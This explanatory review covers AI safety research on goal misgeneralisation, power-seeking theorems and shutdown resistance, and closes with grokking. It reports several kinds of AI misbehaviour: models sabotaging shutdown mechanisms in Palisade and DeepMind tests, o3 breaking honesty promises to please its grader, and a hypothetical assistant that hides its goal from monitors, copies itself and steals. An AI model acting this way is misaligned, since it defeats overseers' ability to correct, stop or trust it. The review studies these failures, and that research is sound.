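The researchers later recalled how much adjustment the examples had needed. They had planned the shield-collecting failure in Monster Gridworld from the start, but early agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Other agents wandered almost at random, perhaps because apples and shields were packed so densely that planning a route helped little. Tree Gridworld began as a never-ending version of the monster game, but the researchers couldn't find a learning algorithm that got the agent even to collect shields, so they simplified it to a game about trees. The arithmetic prompt worked immediately.

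Another idea for producing a misgeneralised goal never worked. The idea was that a language model that summarised news articles might learn that stating real-world facts was important, and then invent facts when it summarised an essay that had none. The model did sometimes make things up, but it mostly just behaved oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

The effort it took to produce these misgeneralised goals does not show that they are rare, because most of the adjustments to the gridworlds made the agents more competent. Small agents of that period were often bad at their tasks, and an agent needs some competence before it can pursue any goal, right or wrong.

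### How rare the telling cases have to be

In 2022 the group called for more systematic work, such as estimating how many of the features that stay fixed in training lead to a wrong goal once they vary. Researchers have since answered parts of this in simulated mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, varied the share of training levels in which the true goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. In one maze, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In a third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and there were usually plenty of chests. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. The threshold varies between games, so the 2% figure from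 CoinRun can't be assumed to apply to others.

They also tested their proposed level-picking adversary. In the corner maze, every version of it worked when 1% of the levels distinguished the goals. The strongest version could make edited copies of difficult levels and had access to the best possible score on each level. It was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of goal-distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

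The best possible score is unknown in practice, so a realistic adversary has to estimate it from the agent's best score so far. In the chest maze, this made the level-editing version do worse than ordinary training. An agent that collects spare keys rarely gets a high score by luck when there are few chests, so the adversary underestimates how much better the agent could have done. The method is weakest where the agent has never found the right behaviour by chance.

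### Predicting which goal an agent learns

Training can allow several goals, and early results weren't encouraging about predicting which one an agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way, so it appeared to favour colour over shape.

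Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this preference in a simplified version of the maze, with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the target through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with the same procedure but a different random seed could change an agent's preference.

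*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found much more order in how agents' goals generalise. Brown and Young are at the University of Cambridge, and Young is also at Geodesic Research. Their study isn't a DeepMind project, but it takes up the problem that DeepMind helped to define. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most of the agents were then trained on a different target. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

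Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so it could have chosen inconsistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(score A − score B)). When fitted to three quarters of the data, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had largely coherent preferences, including for colours and shapes they had never seen. Shape mattered more than colour to these agents, the reverse of Langosco's result, so neither preference holds in general.

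The first stage of training also affected the final goals. Brown and Young built a model to predict this effect. In the model, an agent has a value for each feature, and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target's score reaches a fixed level. In a simplified example, suppose that level is 4, all values start at 0, and all features learn equally fast.

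| After training on | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a red cross, then a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| a black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first stage, a black cross already scores 2 because of its shape. It needs only 2 more points, which "black" and "cross" share equally. The agent ends up valuing red more than black, although its latest training was entirely about a black object. Between a red ring and a black ring, it would prefer the red one.

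In the real agents, too, features from the first stage kept their value, features shared by both targets grew stronger, and the shared feature held back the learning of new ones. The full model adds different learning speeds and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, compared with 4.8 million parameters in each agent's network. Brown and Young fitted it across 298 agents (the original 108 plus others trained with a distracting object in the maze). A version fitted only to agents with one training stage could predict the preferences of agents with two.

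Order matters less than the example suggests, since a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. All the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm. Brown and Young trained each pipeline with a single seed, but they argue that the large number of similar pipelines partly makes up for this. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, it would be good to repeat the pipelines with many seeds.

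### From mazes to language models

Language models can also learn behaviour that depends on an irrelevant detail of their training tasks. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that was certain to do this. They fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 3 1B model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly if the question is labelled A and refuses if it is labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The model learned to play each character about half the time.

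They then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The training had selected Alice because she did well on A, so the model also adopted her refusals on B. The effect also appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In another version, which labelled tasks by year, training on 2025 tasks left the model underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks still didn't help with 2027. As in Tree Gridworld, continued training always came too late. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these characters themselves and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of failure, but doesn't measure how often it does.

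In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a goal that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers wanted or what its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, rewarded. The two normally agree, so the model's ordinary behaviour can't show which it was learning.

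The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
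|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended far more on its prediction of what the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests, models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the graders rewarded the right behaviour throughout, which is hard to establish for a training run this large.

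Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles how commercial models are trained, and the usual remedy of widening the training data looks weakest here. Moving the coin worked in CoinRun because an agent that ran to the wall then lost points. But a model that correctly predicts its grader loses no points when developers add new kinds of tasks, because each new task also has a grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that wider training data may not be enough to remove this goal.

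## Whether a misgeneralised goal leads to power-seeking

The wrong goals in these experiments did very little damage. An agent that runs past a coin only loses some points. The worry is that a more capable system with a wrong goal could have reasons to deceive its designers, avoid shutdown or take resources from people.

### Two systems that look the same in training

Shah and colleagues imagine two very knowledgeable and intelligent AI systems. A1 does its task as the designers intended. A2 has a different goal, but it also does the task well because it knows that the designers may shut it down if it behaves badly, which would stop it from achieving that goal. The two behave identically in training, so training could produce either, even with a flawless scoring function. If it produces A2, the designers have a system that looks for ways around their oversight.

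More varied training may not get rid of A2, because it behaves well whenever it expects the designers to notice. Shah and colleagues see one weakness in A2, which is that it must know the designers would object to its plans. Otherwise it would have no reason to hide them. Interpretability tools, or other models that help with evaluation, might detect that knowledge, although training could then produce a model that deceives the tools as well.

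Their most detailed story is about a coding assistant that writes pull requests, like the model in Shah's *Pop quiz*, and has access to the internet. The company that trained it wants useful features, but the assistant has learned the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button. At first the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, so nobody notices that its goal is different. Then the assistant learns from its reading that it is a neural network, and that the researchers monitoring it would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic. It waits until it is confident of going unnoticed, then hacks into other computers and runs copies of itself there. The copies steal billions of dollars and use the money to bribe people to click "merge" on pull requests, whatever they contain. They also empty the bank accounts of anyone who tries to interfere.

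Shah and colleagues call the story speculative and don't expect it to happen as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

A misgeneralised goal doesn't always lead to such ambitious behaviour. In another of their hypothetical cases, an assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book a restaurant whenever Alice wanted to see a friend. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant manipulates her by reminding her how much she misses the curry and telling her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. It doesn't steal anything or copy itself.

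The coding assistant turns to crime because money, extra copies and freedom from interference would get it more clicks. Many researchers expect the same means to be useful for most goals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *instrumental convergence*. If they are right, which wrong goal a system has learned matters less.

### The result for randomly chosen goals

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open.

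*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the counting with a Pac-Man example. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives the ghost 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so Pac-Man prefers to die. Swapping the ghost's score with either fruit's makes that fruit the best outcome. Of the six ways to assign the three scores, two favour death and four favour survival.

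They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if swaps like these change its choice, even if it isn't optimal. Choosing an outcome at random, for instance, leads to fruit two times out of three. But a Pac-Man that walks into the ghost whatever the scores are isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

However, designers train agents to make some goals more likely than others, rather than picking goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who were both at DeepMind, therefore asked in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* whether the result still holds after training.

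### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar divide states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one. In CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. Because the condition applies only to visited states, a training-compatible goal remains training-compatible when the rewards of the unvisited states are rearranged.

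The agent now arrives in a new state. One action certainly leads to shutdown, a final state that gives its reward once. The other actions lead elsewhere, including to *recurrent* states, which the agent can return to again and again. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. The value of returning to a recurrent state depends on its discounted visit count,

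V = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × (probability that the agent is in the state at step t),

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the agent can get there in one step and stay, V is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If it takes 30 steps to get there, V is only about 0.47. With γ at 0.99, the same distant state has a V of about 75.

The proof uses the same kind of swap as the Pac-Man example. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, a recurrent state is worth 3 per visit, and V is 2. Shutdown gives 10 and the recurrent state gives 3 × 2 = 6, so the agent shuts down. After swapping the two rewards, shutdown gives 3 and the recurrent state gives 10 × 2 = 20, so the agent stays on. This works whenever V is greater than 1. If there are n such recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, and no two goals share a counterpart. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals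 therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. As γ rises, more distant states qualify and n grows.

### An example with ten outcomes

A simpler case shows where this fraction comes from. Suppose an agent can choose between shutdown and nine other outcomes, receives the value of its choice only once, and saw none of the ten in training. Suppose also that the values are *exchangeable*, meaning that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best for one goal in ten, which matches the theorem's fraction for n = 9.

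The fraction is a lower limit, because repeated visits make the alternatives more attractive. Suppose the ten values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the value of whichever of the nine alternatives it chooses twice. It then prefers shutdown only if shutdown's value is more than double the highest of the other nine, which has a probability of (1/10) × (1/2)⁹, or one in 5,120.

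Training can also change the figure substantially. In the table, any value that training does not determine follows the same distribution, and each outcome again gives its reward once.

| What training has settled | Share of goals for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Seven of the nine alternatives are worth 0 | 33% |
| The nine alternatives share one value, still unknown | 50% |
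| Shutdown is worth 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Shutdown is worth 0.9 | 39% |
| Shutdown is worth 0.99 | 91% |

The one-in-ten figure thus holds only if training taught the agent nothing relevant to the choice. The theorem doesn't cover the last three rows, because it applies only when the agent never visited the shutdown state in training. If training had included shutdowns, swapping the rewards might produce a goal that no longer fits the training data.

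### The six assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and say they would like future work to relax them and examine how likely they are to hold.

- *The agent learns a goal.* For simplicity they treat the goal as a reward function, though not necessarily the one that the designers used.
- *Training picks the goal at random from the training-compatible set.* This leaves out inductive bias.
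- *The numbers of states and actions are finite.* The proof counts rearrangements of a finite list of rewards.
- *Rewards are never negative.* Suppose that shutdown costs 1, an alternative costs 2 per visit and V is 10. After the swap, shutdown costs 2 but the alternative costs 10 in total, so the agent still shuts down.
- *The discount factor is high.* An impatient agent gains little from visiting a state repeatedly.
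- *The new situation is cut off from training.* The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar give CoinRun as a case where this happens, but a working assistant would probably soon be back among familiar requests.

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna ask whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting would resist it in a similar one. They prove that a small enough change in setting, by a suitable measure of similarity, won't make a near-optimal agent take longer to shut down. They prove a related result for agents that meet certain conditions, which they say hold for various models, including language models. But they find natural cases in which an arbitrarily small change can produce an agent that never shuts down.

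### Learned goals are not random draws

The assumption of a random draw has attracted the most direct criticism. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) compares the trained agent to a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. Having more options hardly changes the chance that a decent person walks away, because what they know about theft and cruelty carries over to albino snakes. Under the random-draw assumption, though, a goal that favours stealing the snake is as likely as its counterpart that favours leaving it, so each new option makes walking away less likely. Thorstad thinks this conflicts with what researchers know about current models, which learn general concepts and apply them to new cases.

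The CoinRun results support the same conclusion. The training data included no levels with the coin in the middle, so the training-compatible set also contains goals such as standing on a particular ledge or jumping on the spot. Such arbitrary goals vastly outnumber "get the coin" and "go right". If training had selected a goal from this set at random, the agents would probably have done something arbitrary, but they ran right. Brown and Young's maze agents also chose fairly predictably between unfamiliar objects.

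Someone can accept all this and still expect power-seeking, because the theorem only has to predict one tendency, and a goal doesn't have to be random to produce it. "Go right", "collect shields" and "chop trees" are all easier to pursue while the agent is running. But this argument depends on which goals training produces, and counting the possible goals adds little to it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) derives an incentive against human override from premises about the agent's persistence, without counting goals or assuming how likely each one is. It concedes that this gives only the direction of the incentive. Without the size, we can't predict what the agent will do.

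A trained agent may also have no single fixed goal. Two parts of the CoinRun agent, for example, had learned different goals. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they use "reward function" loosely, since reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward elsewhere. Their result partly addresses this objection, because it covers any retargetable way of making decisions, not just perfect optimisers. They also speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, since people want to direct AI to many different tasks. The proof doesn't settle whether the training of a modern language model is retargetable in the required sense, which is an empirical question.

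### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Even if its assumptions held, the theorem would cover only a narrow kind of power-seeking. The agent chooses not to switch itself off, but nobody has asked it to, and it can stay on without harming or deceiving anyone.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "premise shifting". To support fears of catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, not just that they tend to keep their options open. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, he argues that designers will exercise judgement when they choose how to train a system. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds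 that, for some goals, an agent can put itself in a better position to succeed without disempowering anyone.

In his later paper, Thorstad also considers what changes when a person explicitly asks for the shutdown. The request is evidence that continuing might be dangerous, so an agent that cares about the consequences may now prefer to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad's dog would like to eat whatever it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. This argument barely applies to A2, which by assumption already knows what its designers want and doesn't share their aims. Thorstad says that anyone who assumes that degree of indifference has to argue for it, because imperfect training doesn't guarantee it.

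Other philosophers have questioned instrumental convergence itself. Thorstad cites a result by Dmitri Gallow that random desires favour only a few general means: preserving options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less to chance. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* contends that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim about goal preservation, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a system like A2 has one less reason to hide from retraining, but it could still have reason to avoid shutdown.

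Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. He drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards and considers any agent that maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance about its final goals, he draws its utilities at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, as in the ten-outcome example. He finds that power is a convergent goal in several senses. But without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power, and then the result can't be used to predict what it will do. The result is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about its favourite. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and is unsure how hard it will be to train out unwanted tendencies.

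On this view, the theory is least informative about systems that people can test today. It matters more for a system like the coding assistant in the story, which could overpower anyone who tried to stop it.

### A shutdown test with a simpler explanation

Language models have nevertheless resisted shutdown in experiments. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish.

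At Shah's suggestion, Nanda's interpretability group investigated why in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test in which a model had to run a command to get each problem, then submit all its answers at the end. The third time the model ran the command, it learned that the next use would shut it down. Complying meant running the command anyway, which made it impossible to submit the answers. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

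| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model would replace it and it would be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown came only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except running the command straight away as a failure to comply, so the low first figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time. It often just tried to submit early or save its results. In the second version, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run. Whenever it failed to comply in that version, its reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or avoid losing its work.

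In 89% of Gemini's failures in the second version, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One commenter thought the instruction was clear enough, and compared it to telling someone in a maths quiz to let a visitor take their pen. A researcher replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player there might think a warning that the game will end early is part of the game.

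The clearer instructions in the third version both put shutdown first and told Gemini to keep running the command, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands as a way of accepting shutdown. So some of the earlier "failures" were probably attempts to comply. Under the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully over 500 runs, with or without the threat of replacement.

The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. They didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but thought the test couldn't measure one because behaviour depended so much on the wording. They also didn't claim that their wording would work in every setting.

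Palisade's results are more mixed. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Thorstad reports that an instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. The most forceful wording brought Grok 4 down to 2%. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their version of the test and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. They didn't report testing Grok 4, so their explanation has less support for the model that resisted most.

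In the comments, a critic argued that the experiment had missed the point. The critic said that an AI that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is already following the logic of instrumental convergence, and for now just gives more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers agreed that a task can give a model a reason to stay on, but distinguished this from a drive that is built in by training and persists across tasks. The researcher thought the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid if developers can set the goal in each conversation and add "always allow shutdown" as an overriding rule. The critic replied that the risk remains even if the goal changes with each conversation, because almost any goal gives the model the same reason to avoid shutdown.

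The goal that conflicted with shutdown came from the prompt rather than from training, so this experiment doesn't directly test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. But it is evidence against treating the values of unfamiliar outcomes as random. Gemini's training probably didn't include this exact situation, but its training in following instructions carried over. A closer test would fine-tune a model to have a goal that conflicts with shutdown. One commenter suggested this, and a researcher expected stronger resistance.

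Models may interfere with a shutdown for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models.

Google DeepMind's team has since developed broader tests of whether Gemini will sabotage its users' or developers' work. According to Shah and Farquhar, some place an opportunity for sabotage in a situation taken from real use, so that the model will find the test harder to recognise. Another tool, Gram, automates the search for sabotage and then looks for its cause. In some of the team's alignment tests, Gemini behaved worse when it recognised that it was being evaluated, because it thought the evaluation was a test of strategic skill. A2 would instead behave better whenever it suspected a test. Shah and Farquhar guess that their realistic tests would miss a very competent schemer of that kind, but might catch an early, less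 skilful one.

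## The circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking

The random draw in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem leaves out inductive bias. This bias is hard to study in a large model because nobody can list all the solutions that fit the training data. Grokking is a much simpler case, in which a network trained on certain small tasks finds one solution that fits its training data, then much later switches to a very different one that also fits. Only the second solution works on new examples, so researchers can tell which one the network is using.

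*Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) first reported this behaviour in small networks trained on artificial datasets. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposed that the second solution replaces the first because it produces the same outputs with smaller parameters.

In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, the lead author, Vikrant Varma, gave two reasons why a safety researcher might have cared about grokking. The first was that, on the surface, a network seems to behave normally and then suddenly understand something and generalise very differently. The second, which drew Varma to the problem, was that grokking was very confusing, and explaining it might help show which programs training tends to find.

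### Addition modulo 113

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Each number can be anything from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Researchers train a network on a random selection of these pairs and test it on the rest.

One DeepMind network, which the researchers picked at random as an illustration, answered every training sum correctly by step 200 but did badly on the test sums. Its test loss only started to fall at about step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalised well. Training accuracy alone would not have shown this improvement, because it was already perfect.

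The network's first solution is to memorise an answer for each training sum. The second is a method of addition that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found by taking apart a network that had grokked. It works like a dial. The network turns the dial through an angle proportional to the first number, then through another for the second. Full turns make no difference to where the dial ends up, just as multiples of 113 make no difference to the remainder. The network gives each possible answer c an output score, or *logit*, of

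Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k, the network's "key frequencies". For 100 + 50, the right answer makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine is 1, the highest possible value. The wrong answer 38 still scores 0.998 when k is 1, but −0.94 when k is 50. With several frequencies, the right answer stands out clearly.

### What training can still improve

A network that gets every training sum right would seem to have nothing left to learn. But training minimises a loss, and the loss can still fall. Varma and colleagues write it as

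L = L_x-ent + α × ½P².

The first term, cross-entropy, is the same −ln p penalty as in pretraining, averaged over the training examples. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The second term is weight decay, where P is the *parameter norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters) and α sets the penalty's strength.

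Suppose the right answer has a logit of 5 and the other 112 answers have logits of 0. The cross-entropy is ln(1 + 112e⁻⁵), or about 0.56. Doubling every logit cuts it to about 0.005, although the network's answers haven't changed. Once every training answer is right, scaling up all the logits always lowers the cross-entropy, because it makes the network more confident in those answers.

A network usually needs larger parameters to produce larger logits, and weight decay penalizes large parameters. Doubling every parameter quadruples the penalty. Training therefore settles where the benefit of slightly more confident predictions equals the added penalty from slightly larger parameters.

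A network can contain two circuits that both give the right training answers, one of which is more *efficient*, meaning it needs smaller parameters to produce the same logits. Training can reduce the penalty without changing the logits by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other, so it continues to change the network long after training accuracy is perfect.

### The three ingredients

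Efficiency alone doesn't explain the delay. If training could build the efficient circuit immediately, the network would generalise from the start. Varma and colleagues argue that grokking needs three ingredients:

- *A generalising circuit.* The task has a solution that works on new examples, as well as a memorising one that doesn't, and both do well in training.
- *Efficiency.* The generalising circuit achieves the same training loss with a smaller parameter norm.
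- *Slow and fast learning.* Training builds the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

The memorising circuit develops first and brings training accuracy to 100%. The generalising circuit then grows, and training shifts parameter norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

Test accuracy can stay flat for much of this time because, on a new sum, the memorising circuit may still produce a large logit for a wrong answer and outweigh a generalising circuit that is already present. In the randomly picked network, the generalising circuit's logit for the right answer had overtaken the memorising circuit's by about step 1,500, some 2,000 steps before the test loss began to fall. The exact timing is uncertain because the researchers' method for separating the two circuits' logits tends to overestimate the generalising circuit's logit.

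### A model made of two lookup tables

To check that these three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a toy model out of two fixed lookup tables. On a training input, both tables give the right answer a logit of 1. On a test input, the generalising table still does this, but the memorising table gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The model adds the two together:

logit = w_G × generalising table + w_M × memorising table.

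Training can change only the weights w_G and w_M. At a weight of 1, the generalising table has a norm of 1 and the memorising table a norm of 2, so the generalising table is more efficient.

The researchers also needed a way to make one weight grow slowly, so they made each weight the product of two numbers that training adjusts separately. The first number starts at 0 for both tables. The second starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising one. The first number grows at a rate proportional to the second, and the model then multiplies the two, so the weight's initial growth rate is proportional to the square of the second number. At the start, w_G therefore grows at 0.005², or one 40,000th, of the speed of w_M.

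They ran three versions, keeping the memorising table the same in each.

| Version | Generalising norm | Generalising weight at first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | Grows slowly | Grokking: test loss falls late |
| Generalising less efficient | 4 | Grows slowly | Test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | Grows fast | Test loss falls along with training loss |

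In the first version, the generalising weight did not grow significantly until about step 2,500. It then took over from the memorising weight, and the total norm fell. Removing the remaining ingredient, the generalising circuit, would leave only a table that gets every test input wrong.

How far the generalising table takes over depends on how quickly logits grow with the parameters. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. The toy model borrows this rule with κ set to 1.2, which makes the penalty on a table proportional to w^(5/3) times its squared norm. Moving a little weight from one table to the other doesn't change the training logits, so the best split is the one where such a move no longer saves anything. That happens when

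w_G^(2/3) × 1² = w_M^(2/3) × 2²,

or when w_G is eight times w_M. A table with half the norm gets eight times the weight, but the other keeps a small share. If κ were 2 or more, the most efficient table would get everything.

The simulation tests little beyond the logic of the explanation. The researchers put each ingredient in by hand, and they say the simulation isn't meant to predict the course of real grokking. Real circuits also share parameters, as Varma acknowledged to AXRP, whereas the simulation's tables interact only when the model adds their logits.

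Researchers still don't know why real generalising circuits develop slowly. The two-number trick is based on the idea that a generalising circuit has several parts that are useful only together, so training does little to strengthen each part until the others exist. By contrast, a network can memorise one sum without having memorised any other.

### Why memorising gets costlier

The toy model assumes that generalising is more efficient, so it can't explain why it is. Varma and colleagues explain this by considering what happens when the training data grows by one example.

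A network that already predicts a new training example correctly doesn't have to change to fit it. A circuit that really adds modulo 113 gets every new sum right, so its efficiency should stay the same however many sums there are. A memorising circuit will nearly always get a new sum wrong, so it needs extra or larger parameters to store the answer and becomes less efficient. Fitting an extra example can't make it more efficient, because any more efficient solution for the larger dataset would also have worked on the smaller one.

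Memorising only three or four sums is plausibly more efficient than building a circuit for addition, though this is a hypothesis. As the dataset grows, memorising would become steadily less efficient, while the efficiency of generalising would stay constant. The researchers call the dataset size at which the two would be equally efficient the *critical dataset size*, D_crit.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a generalising circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce logits of a given size, regardless of the number of training examples, D. Suppose also that a memorising circuit uses one parameter of size 1 per example, so it needs a norm of √D to produce logits of the same size. The norms are equal when √D = 30, so D_crit is 900.

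| Training examples | Memorising norm | Memorising ½P² | Generalising ½P² | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 450 | Memorising |
| 400 | 20 | 200 | 450 | Memorising |
| 900 | 30 | 450 | 450 | Equal |
| 1,600 | 40 | 800 | 450 | Generalising |
| 3,600 | 60 | 1,800 | 450 | Generalising |

The loss multiplies both penalties by α, the strength of weight decay. With 400 examples, the penalties for memorising and generalising are 20 and 45 when α is 0.1, and 200 and 450 when α is 1. Memorising has the smaller penalty in both cases, so α shouldn't affect the critical dataset size, although it may affect how long the network takes to switch.

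### Measuring efficiency

The researchers derived four predictions from this account and tested them on one-layer transformers, small versions of the kind of network behind language models. They used addition modulo 113 for the main results and repeated some of the experiments on nine other tasks.

The researchers' first prediction was that memorising would become less efficient as the dataset grew, but generalising would not. Testing this required networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They made pure memorisers by training networks on random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. For pure generalisers, they used large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the dial method. They then varied the dataset size, weight decay and random seed, and recorded each network's parameter norm and its logit for the right answer.

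As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce a given logit when they had more examples to store, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size.

The random-label networks may not memorise in quite the way that a network does early in grokking. Varma and colleagues note that some memorising circuits give the same answer for a + b and b + a, since the two are equal. Random labels presumably don't allow this shortcut, so using them may lead to an overestimate of the parameter norm needed to memorise real sums. That could shift the crossover, but it wouldn't change the direction of the trend.

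### Ungrokking

The second and third predictions concern a network that has already grokked. If someone continues training it on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, so the network should gradually go back to memorising and its test accuracy should collapse. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported it before.

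They trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They had predicted that final accuracy would drop sharply as the subset got smaller, and it did. They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect final accuracy, and the curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. Networks also ungrokked on the other tasks, and for most of these the transition point didn't depend on weight decay either.

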